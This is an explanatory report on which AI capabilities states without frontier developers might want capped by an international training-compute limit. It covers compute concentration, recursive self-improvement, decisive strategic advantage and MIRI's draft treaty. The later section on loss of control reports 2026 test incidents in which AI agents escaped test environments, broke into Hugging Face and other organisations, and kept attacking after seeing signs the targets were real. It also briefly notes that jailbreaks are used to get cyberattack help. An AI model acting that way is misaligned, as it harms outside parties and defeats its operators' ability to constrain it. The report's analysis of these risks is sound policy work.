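# Which AI capabilities states without frontier models have reason to cap

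## Which states cannot train frontier models, and what a training cap would limit

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. US companies train the strongest ones today, and Chinese companies are some months behind. No other country has a developer that can match them, so some 190 governments live with the effects of models they had no part in building.

One proposed response is a training cap, an internationally agreed limit on the computation anyone may use to train a single model. Its designers have to decide which dangerous ability to prevent, called the cap's target capability. Candidates range from help with cyberattacks, which current models can already give, to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, including AI research. A government without frontier models might have good reason to cap one of these abilities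 and no reason to cap another.

A non-frontier state is any state with no developer able to train a frontier model. Non-frontier states that still have influence are usually called middle powers. Scholars of international relations have never agreed on what a middle power is, and writers on AI have tended to limit the term to the most advanced economies outside the US and China. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines an AI middle power by its position in the AI economy. Such a state hosts no frontier developer, so it cannot regulate a model at the point where a company creates it, but its market, regional influence or regulatory activity gives it some say over how companies deploy models and what they must demonstrate. This definition includes Kenya and Nigeria, which a test of wealth would exclude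 and which are drafting some of the strictest duties for AI developers in the sample. It also highlights the limit that matters for a cap, which is that these states cannot stop a company in another country from creating a dangerous model.

Schwab and colleagues take their test for a frontier developer from California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law that sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations of training computation. A country is outside the frontier if, according to published third-party estimates, no developer based there had crossed that threshold by 30 July 2026. France and Canada are awkward cases because Mistral AI in Paris and Cohere in Toronto train and release general-purpose models but fall short of the threshold.

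France has since moved closer. In October 2026 Mistral released a preview of Mistral Large 4, which it trained from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia chips in its own European data centres. The training took roughly two months, according to Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*. Mistral hasn't published how many operations the training took, but if each chip sustained one to two thousand trillion operations a second, the total would be between 2 and 4 × 10²⁵. France would need a run roughly two and a half to five times as large to cross California's line.

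That might not put it at the frontier. *Data on AI Models*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, defines a frontier model as one that ranked in the top ten by training computation when it was released, so the threshold rises whenever the leading developers use more computation to train a new model.

### How concentrated frontier training is

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs data that, since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, leaving about 18% for everyone else. Ownership is more concentrated still, with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together holding an estimated 71% at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which may make up about a third of China's actual total. Even so, Huawei's large data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia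 has about 7% of the capacity of the largest American one.

Only a small part of the remaining 18% goes into frontier training. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* charts Epoch's model estimates up to August 2026 and finds that the US and China account for nearly all the frontier training computation in the database. Other countries have a somewhat larger share when notable models are counted instead. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 from the US in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from France, Canada, the United Kingdom and Hong Kong. But a model can qualify as notable through citations or historical interest, so South Korea's five are evidence of a competent industry but only weak evidence of frontier capability.

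Money also limits which states can train frontier models. The Next Web (2026) reported that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the US and $12.4 billion in China. By comparison, Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* announced a funding round of €3 billion. The Chinese figure leaves out state funding, but it still suggests that a country can stay close to the leaders while spending far less, since the same article put the American lead in model performance at under three percentage points.

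That might encourage a middle power to try. But Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power* that if models keep needing huge amounts of energy, chips and capital, and if AI systems take over AI research (recursive self-improvement), the gap will widen and the followers will never catch up.

### What the other states hold

Non-frontier states differ a great deal in what they could bring to a negotiation, or fall back on if there is none.

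American companies could not train frontier models without chips, equipment and materials from Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, none of which can train such a model itself. This makes chip supply an obvious candidate for a bargaining tool. Stanford HAI notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, and The Asset puts Taiwan's share of the world's contract chipmaking at 70% in 2025. Epoch AI tracks the three components it regards as critical: TSMC's advanced wafers, TSMC's packaging, and high-bandwidth memory. Most of that memory comes from the South Korean firms SK Hynix and Samsung. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and Japan supplies many of the specialised chemicals, blank wafers and tools.

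The European Union and India both have large markets, and the EU uses law to control access to its own. Eleven of the jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues studied have created a body to evaluate AI models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds, up to ordering a model off the market. India has little comparable law, and only one of its nine AI instruments is binding.

The United Arab Emirates is the leading example of a host, a state that offers land, power and capital for other people's computing. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* counts almost 24 GW of announced gigawatt-scale sites in the UAE (5 GW), Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil, though some of them will not be built. All the world's AI data centres drew on about 30 GW in 2025. Baker Institute (2026) credits the Gulf states with a major role in developing and deploying AI, and describes Europe as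 well behind on chipmaking and data centres. But hosts lack control, because the chips arrive under American export licences. Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, presents the licensing terms as a way to keep emerging markets on American infrastructure and security rules.

Britain and France have nuclear weapons and permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Their arsenals deter attack unless some AI capability lets a rival find or disable the weapons. So both have a particular stake in whether anyone gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Britain is also unusual among states without frontier models because Google DeepMind, which is American-owned, has its headquarters in London.

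The last group is low-income states such as Malawi or Chad, which have small markets, little computing power, no part in the chip supply and no deterrent. They are also often absent from negotiations on AI. None of the eleven non-member states that helped negotiate the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI was African.

The groups overlap, since India has a market, a nuclear arsenal and several announced sites. States can also be sorted by criteria other than their holdings. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) identifies South Korea, Singapore and India as "technological swing states", which combine technical capacity with enough freedom of manoeuvre to deal with both superpowers. Taiwan is badly placed by that measure, despite its chips.

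### How a training cap works

The standard measure of a training run's size is the number of additions and multiplications it performs. An outsider can estimate this total by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the duration of the run, as with Mistral above, or from the model's design and the amount of data processed during training. A cap would forbid any single training run from exceeding a set number of operations. Several such thresholds are already in use, though for purposes other than a ban.

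| Operations | Where the line is in use | Rough cost of one run |
|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | Epoch AI's database of large-scale models | hundreds of thousands of dollars or more |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act, which presumes "systemic risk" above it | tens of millions |
| 10²⁶ | California's Senate Bill 53, which defines frontier models by it | hundreds of millions |

Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* (2026) gives the first cost. The other two are that cost scaled up in proportion, and they will fall as chips get cheaper.

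A training cap limits computation as a stand-in for the abilities a government fears. Nobody can test for an ability until the model exists, and by then the company has it. Computation is visible beforehand because it requires thousands of chips in large, power-hungry buildings. It tracks ability fairly well because of what the industry calls scaling laws. These describe how performance improves at predictable rates as models, datasets and computing power grow. This is also why regulators use computation to select models for scrutiny, as Epoch AI observes of the EU's threshold.

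A training cap is an imperfect stand-in for a cap on capabilities, and it becomes less accurate over time as developers find ways to build equally capable models with fewer resources. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters (a model's adjustable numbers) than xAI's Grok 4, yet Stanford HAI found its results comparable on several benchmarks, mainly because its developers carefully selected and cleaned their data. A fixed cap therefore permits more dangerous models each year, and a treaty would have to lower it periodically to stay effective for long.

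Mistral Large 4 illustrates the same problem. The estimate above puts it below California's threshold, yet Mistral says the model ranks among the top five in the world on an independent index of skill at finding and fixing software flaws. That rank is partly inflated because Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra refuse one of the index's tests and so score near zero on it. Even so, Mistral Large 4 is a strong cyber model produced by a fairly modest training run.

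A training cap has to count the training that companies do after the main run. Mistral, for example, planned weeks of further reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) between the preview and the final release. Someone also has to make companies disclose how much training they do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for their largest models, so outsiders are guessing at the quantity that a treaty would limit.

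The right level for a training cap depends on the capability it targets. If the aim is to prevent superintelligence, the cap can in principle be set at or above the size of today's largest runs, because those runs have not produced it. If the aim is to keep hacking skill away from criminals, the cap has to be set below the size of models that companies have already trained, including Mistral Large 4, and it would not affect the copies already in circulation. A cap against systems that humans might lose control of is the hardest to set, because nobody knows at what scale the danger begins. The level also determines which countries' companies the cap restricts. A limit of 10²⁵, but not 10²⁶, would have forbidden France's best model.

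### Three dangers and what a state would ask about each

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool. Mistral says attackers increasingly "jailbreak" leading models, tricking them into answering requests they would otherwise refuse, to get help with cyberattacks. Mistral has a commercial interest in saying so, because it sells defenders a model with fewer refusals, but few in the field would dispute it.

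Loss of control means an AI system acting against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot stop or reverse. In July 2026, two frontier developers and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, each described AI agents that took unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. The institute counted nineteen such events in ten test runs. If such an agent also copied itself beyond its operators' reach, that would be a full loss of control. Schwab and colleagues define loss of control more broadly to include systems that recursively self-improve, though a company could in principle automate its research and stay in charge of it.

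Superintelligence is hypothetical. Segal reports that it could arrive within three to five years if the scaling laws hold, and that other researchers are more sceptical. An example would be a system that does all the work of an AI company's research staff better than they do, and designs weapons or cyberattacks faster than any rival can respond. Such a system may give its owner a decisive strategic advantage if it follows its owner's instructions, but would result in loss of control on the largest scale if it does not.

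A non-frontier state would first want to know how exposed it is to each of these risks. A hospital in Nairobi runs much the same software as one in New York and probably has fewer people to patch it, so misuse may hit poorer states harder. A state's exposure to another country's decisive advantage depends on which country has the advantage and whether the two are allies.

Acting alone, the state can respond to the danger by patching software and policing criminals, but it has very little control over what a foreign company trains. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22% of the AI provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law, and that none of those jurisdictions outside the EU legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop. Prohibitions cover what people do with AI nearly four times as often as what an AI system can do, so enforcement has to wait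 until harm occurs. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends that middle powers specialise in part of the supply chain, align with a superpower, pool sovereignty or hedge between suppliers. Each strategy could improve a state's access to AI, but none would prevent a laboratory in California from training a model.

The last consideration is what the state gives up if nobody ever builds the capability. For many governments, getting a fair share of AI's benefits is more pressing than limiting its risks. Defenders find security flaws with the same skills attackers use, so a cap on cyber ability would take away a tool they already have. A cap on superintelligence would take away nothing that anyone has today, but it would forgo the medicine and growth that such a system might have brought. A non-frontier state has to discount those benefits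 by the chance that the system's owners, or their government, would have kept it to themselves.

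## The case for preventing superintelligence

Amadori, Alfour and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, give the fullest argument that middle powers should want nobody to build superintelligence. They assume that no treaty stops dangerous AI development, and work out what each kind of state would then do. One of them, Andrea Miotti, founded ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. Their argument runs as follows:

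1. Once AI systems do most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves its AI fastest, so its lead grows.
2. A lead that keeps growing turns into a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The superpowers foresee this and race. Either one of them ends up dominating every other state for good, or AI escapes human control, or the country that is losing attacks the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.
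4. A middle power can neither win the race nor stop it, and it loses whichever way the race ends.

A few middle powers have some means of resisting. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could withhold chips and equipment, but Amadori and colleagues expect the superpowers to build their own supply chains within a few years. Britain or France could threaten nuclear retaliation against a dangerous AI project. But the red line would be vague and the punishment all or nothing, so a superpower might well not believe the threat.

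*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean that the leader could neutralise any adversary quickly, while losing almost nothing itself, and could then keep its position indefinitely. Ordinary military superiority falls well short of this. The United States has the world's most expensive armed forces, and North Korea can still deter it.

### Whether AI research can feed on itself

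The argument starts from a feedback loop. AI systems that do AI research find ways to get more ability out of the same chips, and this makes the systems better researchers or lets the same chips run more of them. The loop speeds up or dies out depending on how fast the good ideas run out. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains the number that many models use for this:

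r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research inputs

Suppose research effort grows by 10% and efficiency then rises by 15%, so r is 1.5. If people do the research, the process stops there until somebody hires more people. If AI systems do it, the 15% gain in efficiency is also a 15% gain in research effort, which raises efficiency by about another 22%, and so on. When r is below 1, each gain is smaller than the one before and progress gradually stops.

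Past progress may make r look higher than it is. Many new algorithms help mainly in large training runs, and companies have kept enlarging their runs. During a takeoff lasting months, however, the supply of chips would barely change. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months. But he is guessing at their methods, and he asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

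For now, the best evidence of how far AI research has been automated is OpenAI's account of its own laboratory. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted in September, reports that the company has built an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. In November, OpenAI estimated how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents were much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code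 that serves models to users (25%).

OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so the figures don't isolate a change in the agents' ability. The figures also omit most of the work of directing a laboratory. People at OpenAI do a shrinking share of the research work, but they still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, and high-level planning makes up a minimal share of what the agents produce. Over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that succeeded in the months to July needed at least one human intervention.

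A second set of figures, on pretraining loss, looks more dramatic but is harder to interpret. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first stage of training and before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* in November 2026. Cotra and Denain analysed it for METR, which evaluates frontier models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss (on a logarithmic scale) fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

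AI systems speeding up AI research could produce a break like that, but so could several more ordinary causes. The pseudonymous writer gw points out in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that its president described the model released around the break as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Two years of human research arriving together with a delayed scale-up would produce a break at the same point. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, which fits gw's account.

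Wider measures of ability don't show the same break. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use extra output, as Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, finds that on one of these wider measures, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed during 2024 and Anthropic's during late 2025. Coding agents were too weak in 2024 to explain OpenAI's speedup, which probably came from large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's may have had the same cause.

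The loss data are therefore weak evidence that AI research has begun to speed itself up. The task figures are better evidence because they measure automation directly, and they show that it is partial but rising fast. Forecasts of further automation are rough. In METR's *Notes* (2026), Thomas Kwa describes a simple model in which AI does 99% of AI research and development by about 2032.

Progress could still plateau before superintelligence. Amadori and colleagues admit that they can't forecast that case in detail, but argue that weaker AI would be dangerous too. It might break nuclear deterrence, concentrate power by putting most people out of work, or manipulate voters on a huge scale. Middle powers would also lose diplomatic weight if foreign companies automated large parts of their economies. These are real worries, but they don't support a cap on superintelligence, since systems well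 below it could cause all of them. A better reply is that if progress did plateau, states would give up nothing by banning systems that nobody could build, as long as the limit left today's models alone.

### Whether a lead would be decisive

If the loop does take off, a rival close behind the leader would be accelerating too. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) divides AI ability into levels. A country at a very high level might overwhelm one that has only today's AI, yet have no decisive edge over a country one level down. Theft could keep the gap narrow, because the leading laboratories are unlikely to be secure against it soon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites the political scientist James Fearon, who expects countermeasures to work and doubts that even superintelligence could reliably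 find an enemy's submarines or shoot down all its missiles.

The reply is that a short lead becomes more valuable when progress speeds up. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Their estimate appears in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Rendall and colleagues cite a forecast of a century's technological progress in a decade. At that pace, a six-month lead would be worth five years of ordinary progress. No one knows whether five years is enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. In a simulation model from RAND, an American research organisation, rival blocs converge under some assumptions and diverge irreversibly under others.

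Even if the US and China stayed level with each other, both could be far enough ahead of Brazil or France to impose their will on them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves find it plausible that very advanced AI would give a decisive advantage over a country with today's AI, and a state with no frontier developer is the most likely to have only today's AI. It might buy or copy something more advanced, but its safety would then depend on the superpowers remaining rivals, since each would need a reason to keep supplying it.

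The prospect of a decisive lead could also start a war, even if no state ever gained one. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a nuclear-armed state would see a rival's superintelligence project as a threat to its existence and might gamble on a limited cyber or conventional attack to stop it in time. Strategy games offer some support for this. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) reports that players whose countries were behind frequently started a conflict late in the game to avoid living under the winner's hegemony. Because players risk nothing, these results are a reason to take the danger seriously but don't show how likely it is.

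Other scholars are less pessimistic. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) that faster development could make relations between the great powers more stable. Rendall and colleagues fear a race but don't think China is determined to pursue one yet.

If an attack did come, non-frontier states could be among the first hit. Katzke and Futerman name data centres and chip factories as the likely targets, which would put Taiwan and the Gulf states at risk.

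### The Vassal's Wager

A state that can't compete can still pick a side. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), which models strategic competition over AI, expects that some nations may decline to build their own AI and use an ally's. Amadori and colleagues call this the Vassal's Wager when the stake is superintelligence. A middle power allies with a superpower and hopes that it wins the race and stays benign. For the bet to pay, the patron must

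1. reach overwhelming AI before any of its rivals,
2. keep control of what it has built,
3. avoid a war with the rivals it is beating, and
4. respect its ally's sovereignty afterwards, when the ally has no means of making it do so.

These chances multiply. If a government gave each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, its chance of coming out well would be 24%. The patron's would be 34%, because the patron does not depend on anyone else's goodwill at the end. The numbers are only illustrative, and the conditions conflict, since a patron that slows down to keep control of its systems is less likely to finish first. Still, a government would need to be about 84% sure of each condition to have an even chance of coming out well. The middle power also gives up most of its freedom to act before it knows the outcome.

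A close American ally might say that the last condition is the safest of the four. The US was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not use that position to subjugate Western Europe. A patron that nobody can threaten also has little to gain by bullying its friends. Rendall and colleagues also mention that AGI (AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks) could help countries make binding commitments.

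But a binding commitment would have to take effect before the patron won, while it still needed allies, and no mechanism for that exists yet. It is also unclear who would have to keep the commitment. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to dominate foreign states would give its controllers unprecedented power at home, probably more than democratic checks could survive. Scher and colleagues think between one and ten people might hold that control. A treaty of friendship with the United States would be less reliable if the few executives or officials in control no longer answered to Congress or the courts.

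Amadori and colleagues have separately proposed that middle powers use joint sanctions to press for a ban instead of relying on a patron. Other writers recommend bargaining with a patron for access and guarantees, which might improve middle powers' chances of keeping their sovereignty but would not reduce the risk of war or of losing control of AI.

### Who gives up what

Katzke and Futerman argue that even the United States should not want a race to superintelligence, because the assumptions usually used to justify racing also make it reckless. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and put their survival first. On these assumptions, a rival will fight to prevent another state from building it. Losing control of superintelligence would also be as bad for the state that built it as losing to an enemy. And superintelligence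 would have to arrive very suddenly to be decisive, but sudden progress would make it hardest to control.

One argument for preventing superintelligence is that the superpowers face a trust dilemma, in which each side likes mutual restraint best and races only if it expects the other to race. Reliable verification could therefore be enough to stop both. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

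If Katzke and Futerman are right, Washington and Beijing should want a cap on superintelligence for the same reasons as everyone else. An American official could still rationally disagree. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that racing may not provoke an attack if the rival doesn't understand what superintelligence means, can't see the project, or thinks it can win. An official who believed one of these conditions held, and trusted the engineers to keep control, would see a real chance of gaining from the race. Another model from RAND suggests that incentives will keep favouring speed until coordination rests on common knowledge of the risks.

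States without frontier models have no chance of winning the race to superintelligence, so a cap would not take one from them. Indonesia, for example, could not win even if optimistic assumptions about control or secrecy proved right. It would be exposed to the dangers of the race but would benefit only if the winner chose to share the gains. This is the best reason to think that a cap suits these states better than it suits the two racing states that would have to obey it, and it holds whether or not Katzke and Futerman are right about those two.

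Some states have less reason than others to prevent superintelligence. Taiwan and South Korea earn a lot by selling chips to those racing to build it. Britain might expect generous treatment from an American winner, and a very poor country might accept a fair amount of risk for a chance at much faster growth.

### Measuring something that nobody has built

Training computation is the usual proxy for AI capability, but it becomes less accurate over time. Pachocki proposes that companies adopt shared limits on pretraining loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only once they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss reflects better algorithms as well as more chips, so a limit on loss should go out of date more slowly than a limit on computation.

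Loss, however, ignores everything a model learns after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, publishes the same curve for Anthropic and lists this among the measure's drawbacks. The omission is large, because OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later training, as Don't Worry About the Vase observes. Loss also depends on each company's data and how it splits text into units, so inspectors could not easily hold two companies to the same limit.

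Even with a perfect measure, nobody would know which reading was dangerous. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, said of OpenAI's chart that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. METR also found that the abilities that matter most for this argument, those relevant to AI R&D, are getting harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*).

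Scher and colleagues accept this uncertainty but reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that if nobody can tell when the danger begins, a treaty should halt AI development well before the point where it might. They add that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards the treaty would have to control both how people use that model and how companies train new ones.

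### The limits in MIRI's draft treaty

MIRI therefore sets a very low limit. Its draft would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. A run of that size costs a few million dollars. Training Mistral Large 4 probably took 20 to 40 times as much computation, and even DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much.

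| Activity | Status under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Legal with approval and monitoring, using only approved methods |
| Training below 10²² operations | Legal without approval |
| Keeping chips equal to more than 16 Nvidia H100s | Legal only in monitored facilities |
| Research towards more capable general AI, or that would help cheats evade inspection | Banned |
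| Using existing AI models | Legal |
| Building safe, specialised AI, such as self-driving cars | Legal |

Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip sustained 500 trillion operations a second, roughly half its rated speed, the sixteen would take about two weeks to reach 10²² operations and about four years to reach 10²⁴. A university could therefore own a small cluster without inspectors, but could not complete a banned run on it in a reasonable time. Larger clusters would need inspectors on site at first. MIRI hopes that tamper-resistant devices on the chips could later do some of the inspectors' work.

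In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the number of chips assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Researchers moved other models onto the idle chips, which made up for about 85% of the drop. This supports the decision to watch chips as well as models, since limits on a single model can easily shift computation to other models.

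The research ban is the most intrusive part of the draft. MIRI includes it because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a legal run of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today, about the size of Mistral Large 4. After enough years, home computers would be dangerous and a treaty that monitored only data centres would be useless. Progress should be a little slower for anyone who keeps to the limit, because, as Davidson points out, some algorithms help only in very large runs.

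Under MIRI's proposal, non-frontier states would keep the AI they have now but lose the right to train anything like France's best model. The restrictions would stay in place for decades if necessary. Conditions for lifting them might include a long record of success in making AI systems do what people intend, and strong controls on misuse. The US and China would be the first members of the council in charge, and other states with significant power or leverage over AI might join later.

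A looser limit, just above today's largest training runs, would not restrict France for now. But it would assume that those runs are safe, which MIRI thinks nobody can judge, and it would leave less time to react when algorithms improve.

Automated research has made MIRI's draft agreement harder to enforce since it was written in 2025. The draft relies on intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and interviews to detect banned research, and on only thousands or tens of thousands of people having the skills to do it. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of agent time for every workday of human labour. The agents don't yet accomplish as much in a day as the people, but a small secret team could use them to do the work of a larger one, leaving inspectors fewer people to interview. The draft's limits on training don't settle whether companies could keep using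 existing models for AI research, so negotiators would have to decide.

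## The case for capping systems that humans might lose control of

An AI system could escape its operators' control long before anyone built superintelligence. Suppose one spread through hospital and bank networks, copied itself to rented servers, and kept working after its developer switched off the original. It could do this with the hacking skill of a strong criminal group and the ability to work unattended for weeks, even if it were not better than people at everything and could not help a country win a war. The case for capping such systems therefore holds even if AI never speeds up AI research, and even if the US and China stay evenly matched and neither dominates any other country.

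Damage of this kind would spread beyond the country that caused it, because an AI agent can reach a bank in Nairobi and a bank in New York from the same server. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a MIRI paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a catastrophically dangerous system would threaten the whole world wherever it was developed.

No state would gain from humans losing control of an AI system. By contrast, the winner of a race to superintelligence might hope to dominate its rivals, and a criminal who misuses a model hopes for money. A government might still accept the risk of losing control, because the training run that could produce an uncontrollable system could also produce a very profitable one.

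The states that don't host the developers can do little about that choice. Kenya cannot inspect a model in California, interview the engineers or order the company to switch it off. In *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Nighat Dad, a former member of the UN's scientific panel on AI, says that only a few companies and the governments hosting them have access to the brakes. Kenya might not even hear about an accident. After the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, states signed a convention that obliges them to notify other countries that a nuclear accident could affect, but no comparable treaty covers AI.

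### The incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data for developers around the world. The agents were looking for the answers to OpenAI's hacking test. OpenAI (2026) called the incident unprecedented and disclosed that the agents had also got into four accounts on other online services.

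Hugging Face detected, stopped and announced the intrusion before anyone had publicly identified its source. OpenAI named its own models about a week later, on 21 July. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructs the events from a talk that OpenAI gave at a security conference. OpenAI had found suspicious activity on its own network and asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials. OpenAI learned that its models were responsible only when Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled the credentials because of the attack.

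According to the same timeline, agents had first reached the internet in late May, while OpenAI was training an experimental model. One of the models in the Hugging Face breach was a research prototype that the company never meant to release. Laws that apply when a company puts a model on the market would have applied too late in either case. A training cap applies earlier, which is one reason to prefer it for this danger.

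OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search the records of about 141,000 of its own test runs. On 24 July, it found that its Claude models had broken into three outside organisations since April (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). In the most serious case, a model got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, 15 outside computers ran malicious software that a model had published. Anthropic wrote to all three organisations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the break-ins.

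In August, Anthropic found a fourth case in records that its first search had missed. The case dated from January, so neither the company nor the public knew about it for about seven months. A much wider search then found no other case as serious. *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* (Moon, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in October that its agents had also meddled with government websites during testing. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

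These incidents caused little lasting damage. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the AI tools it hosts, and that its chief executive thanked OpenAI for its help. The best-documented case also involved one American company breaking into another, so it is only indirect evidence of danger to other countries. But the attacks did not depend on where the victim was. Anthropic did not publicly identify the three organisations, according to GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions*, so most governments can't tell whether any of them was in their country.

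Testing foreign models at home would give a government more information, but it would also expose the country to some of the risk. Britain's AI Security Institute had an incident while testing Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's most capable models.

### Accidents or loss of control?

Some experts think the companies and the press have overdramatised this. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out that OpenAI had taken a model without the usual guardrails, connected it to software built for hacking, and told it to hack. He says the model found an odd but rational way to do so. Security experts quoted in SAN's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* add that the agent might never have got out if the test environment had been secure.

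Anthropic at first took a similar view of its own cases. In July it described them as mainly operational failures, because it had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. It later withdrew much of that explanation. Anthropic re-ran parts of the Mythos 5 incident, editing the evidence each time to make it clearer that the targets were real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models did so in about 30%.

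The newer figure is an improvement, though Anthropic is unsure how well a simulation predicts behaviour on the real internet. The company found no sign that any of its models had pursued a goal beyond the assigned task, worked with other agents or tried to hide what it had done. Anthropic is judging its own products, but METR has begun an independent investigation.

Whether anyone lost control depends on the definition. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, asserts in *Statement* (2026) that the companies have already lost control of their products. The incidents don't support him on the strict definition, which requires that operators can't stop or reverse what the system does. Hugging Face stopped the agents on its own servers. Anthropic's test runs had ended before the company noticed the break-ins, and in one of them the model had stopped the attack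 by itself. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, uses a looser definition, under which control is lost when humans cannot *reliably* direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An intrusion that goes unnoticed for seven months suggests that control was not reliable.

### The UN panel's warning

The UN General Assembly set up the panel of 40 independent experts from all regions in 2025. The panel published its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its co-chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, said that losing control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it, and that all three were now present in a real system.

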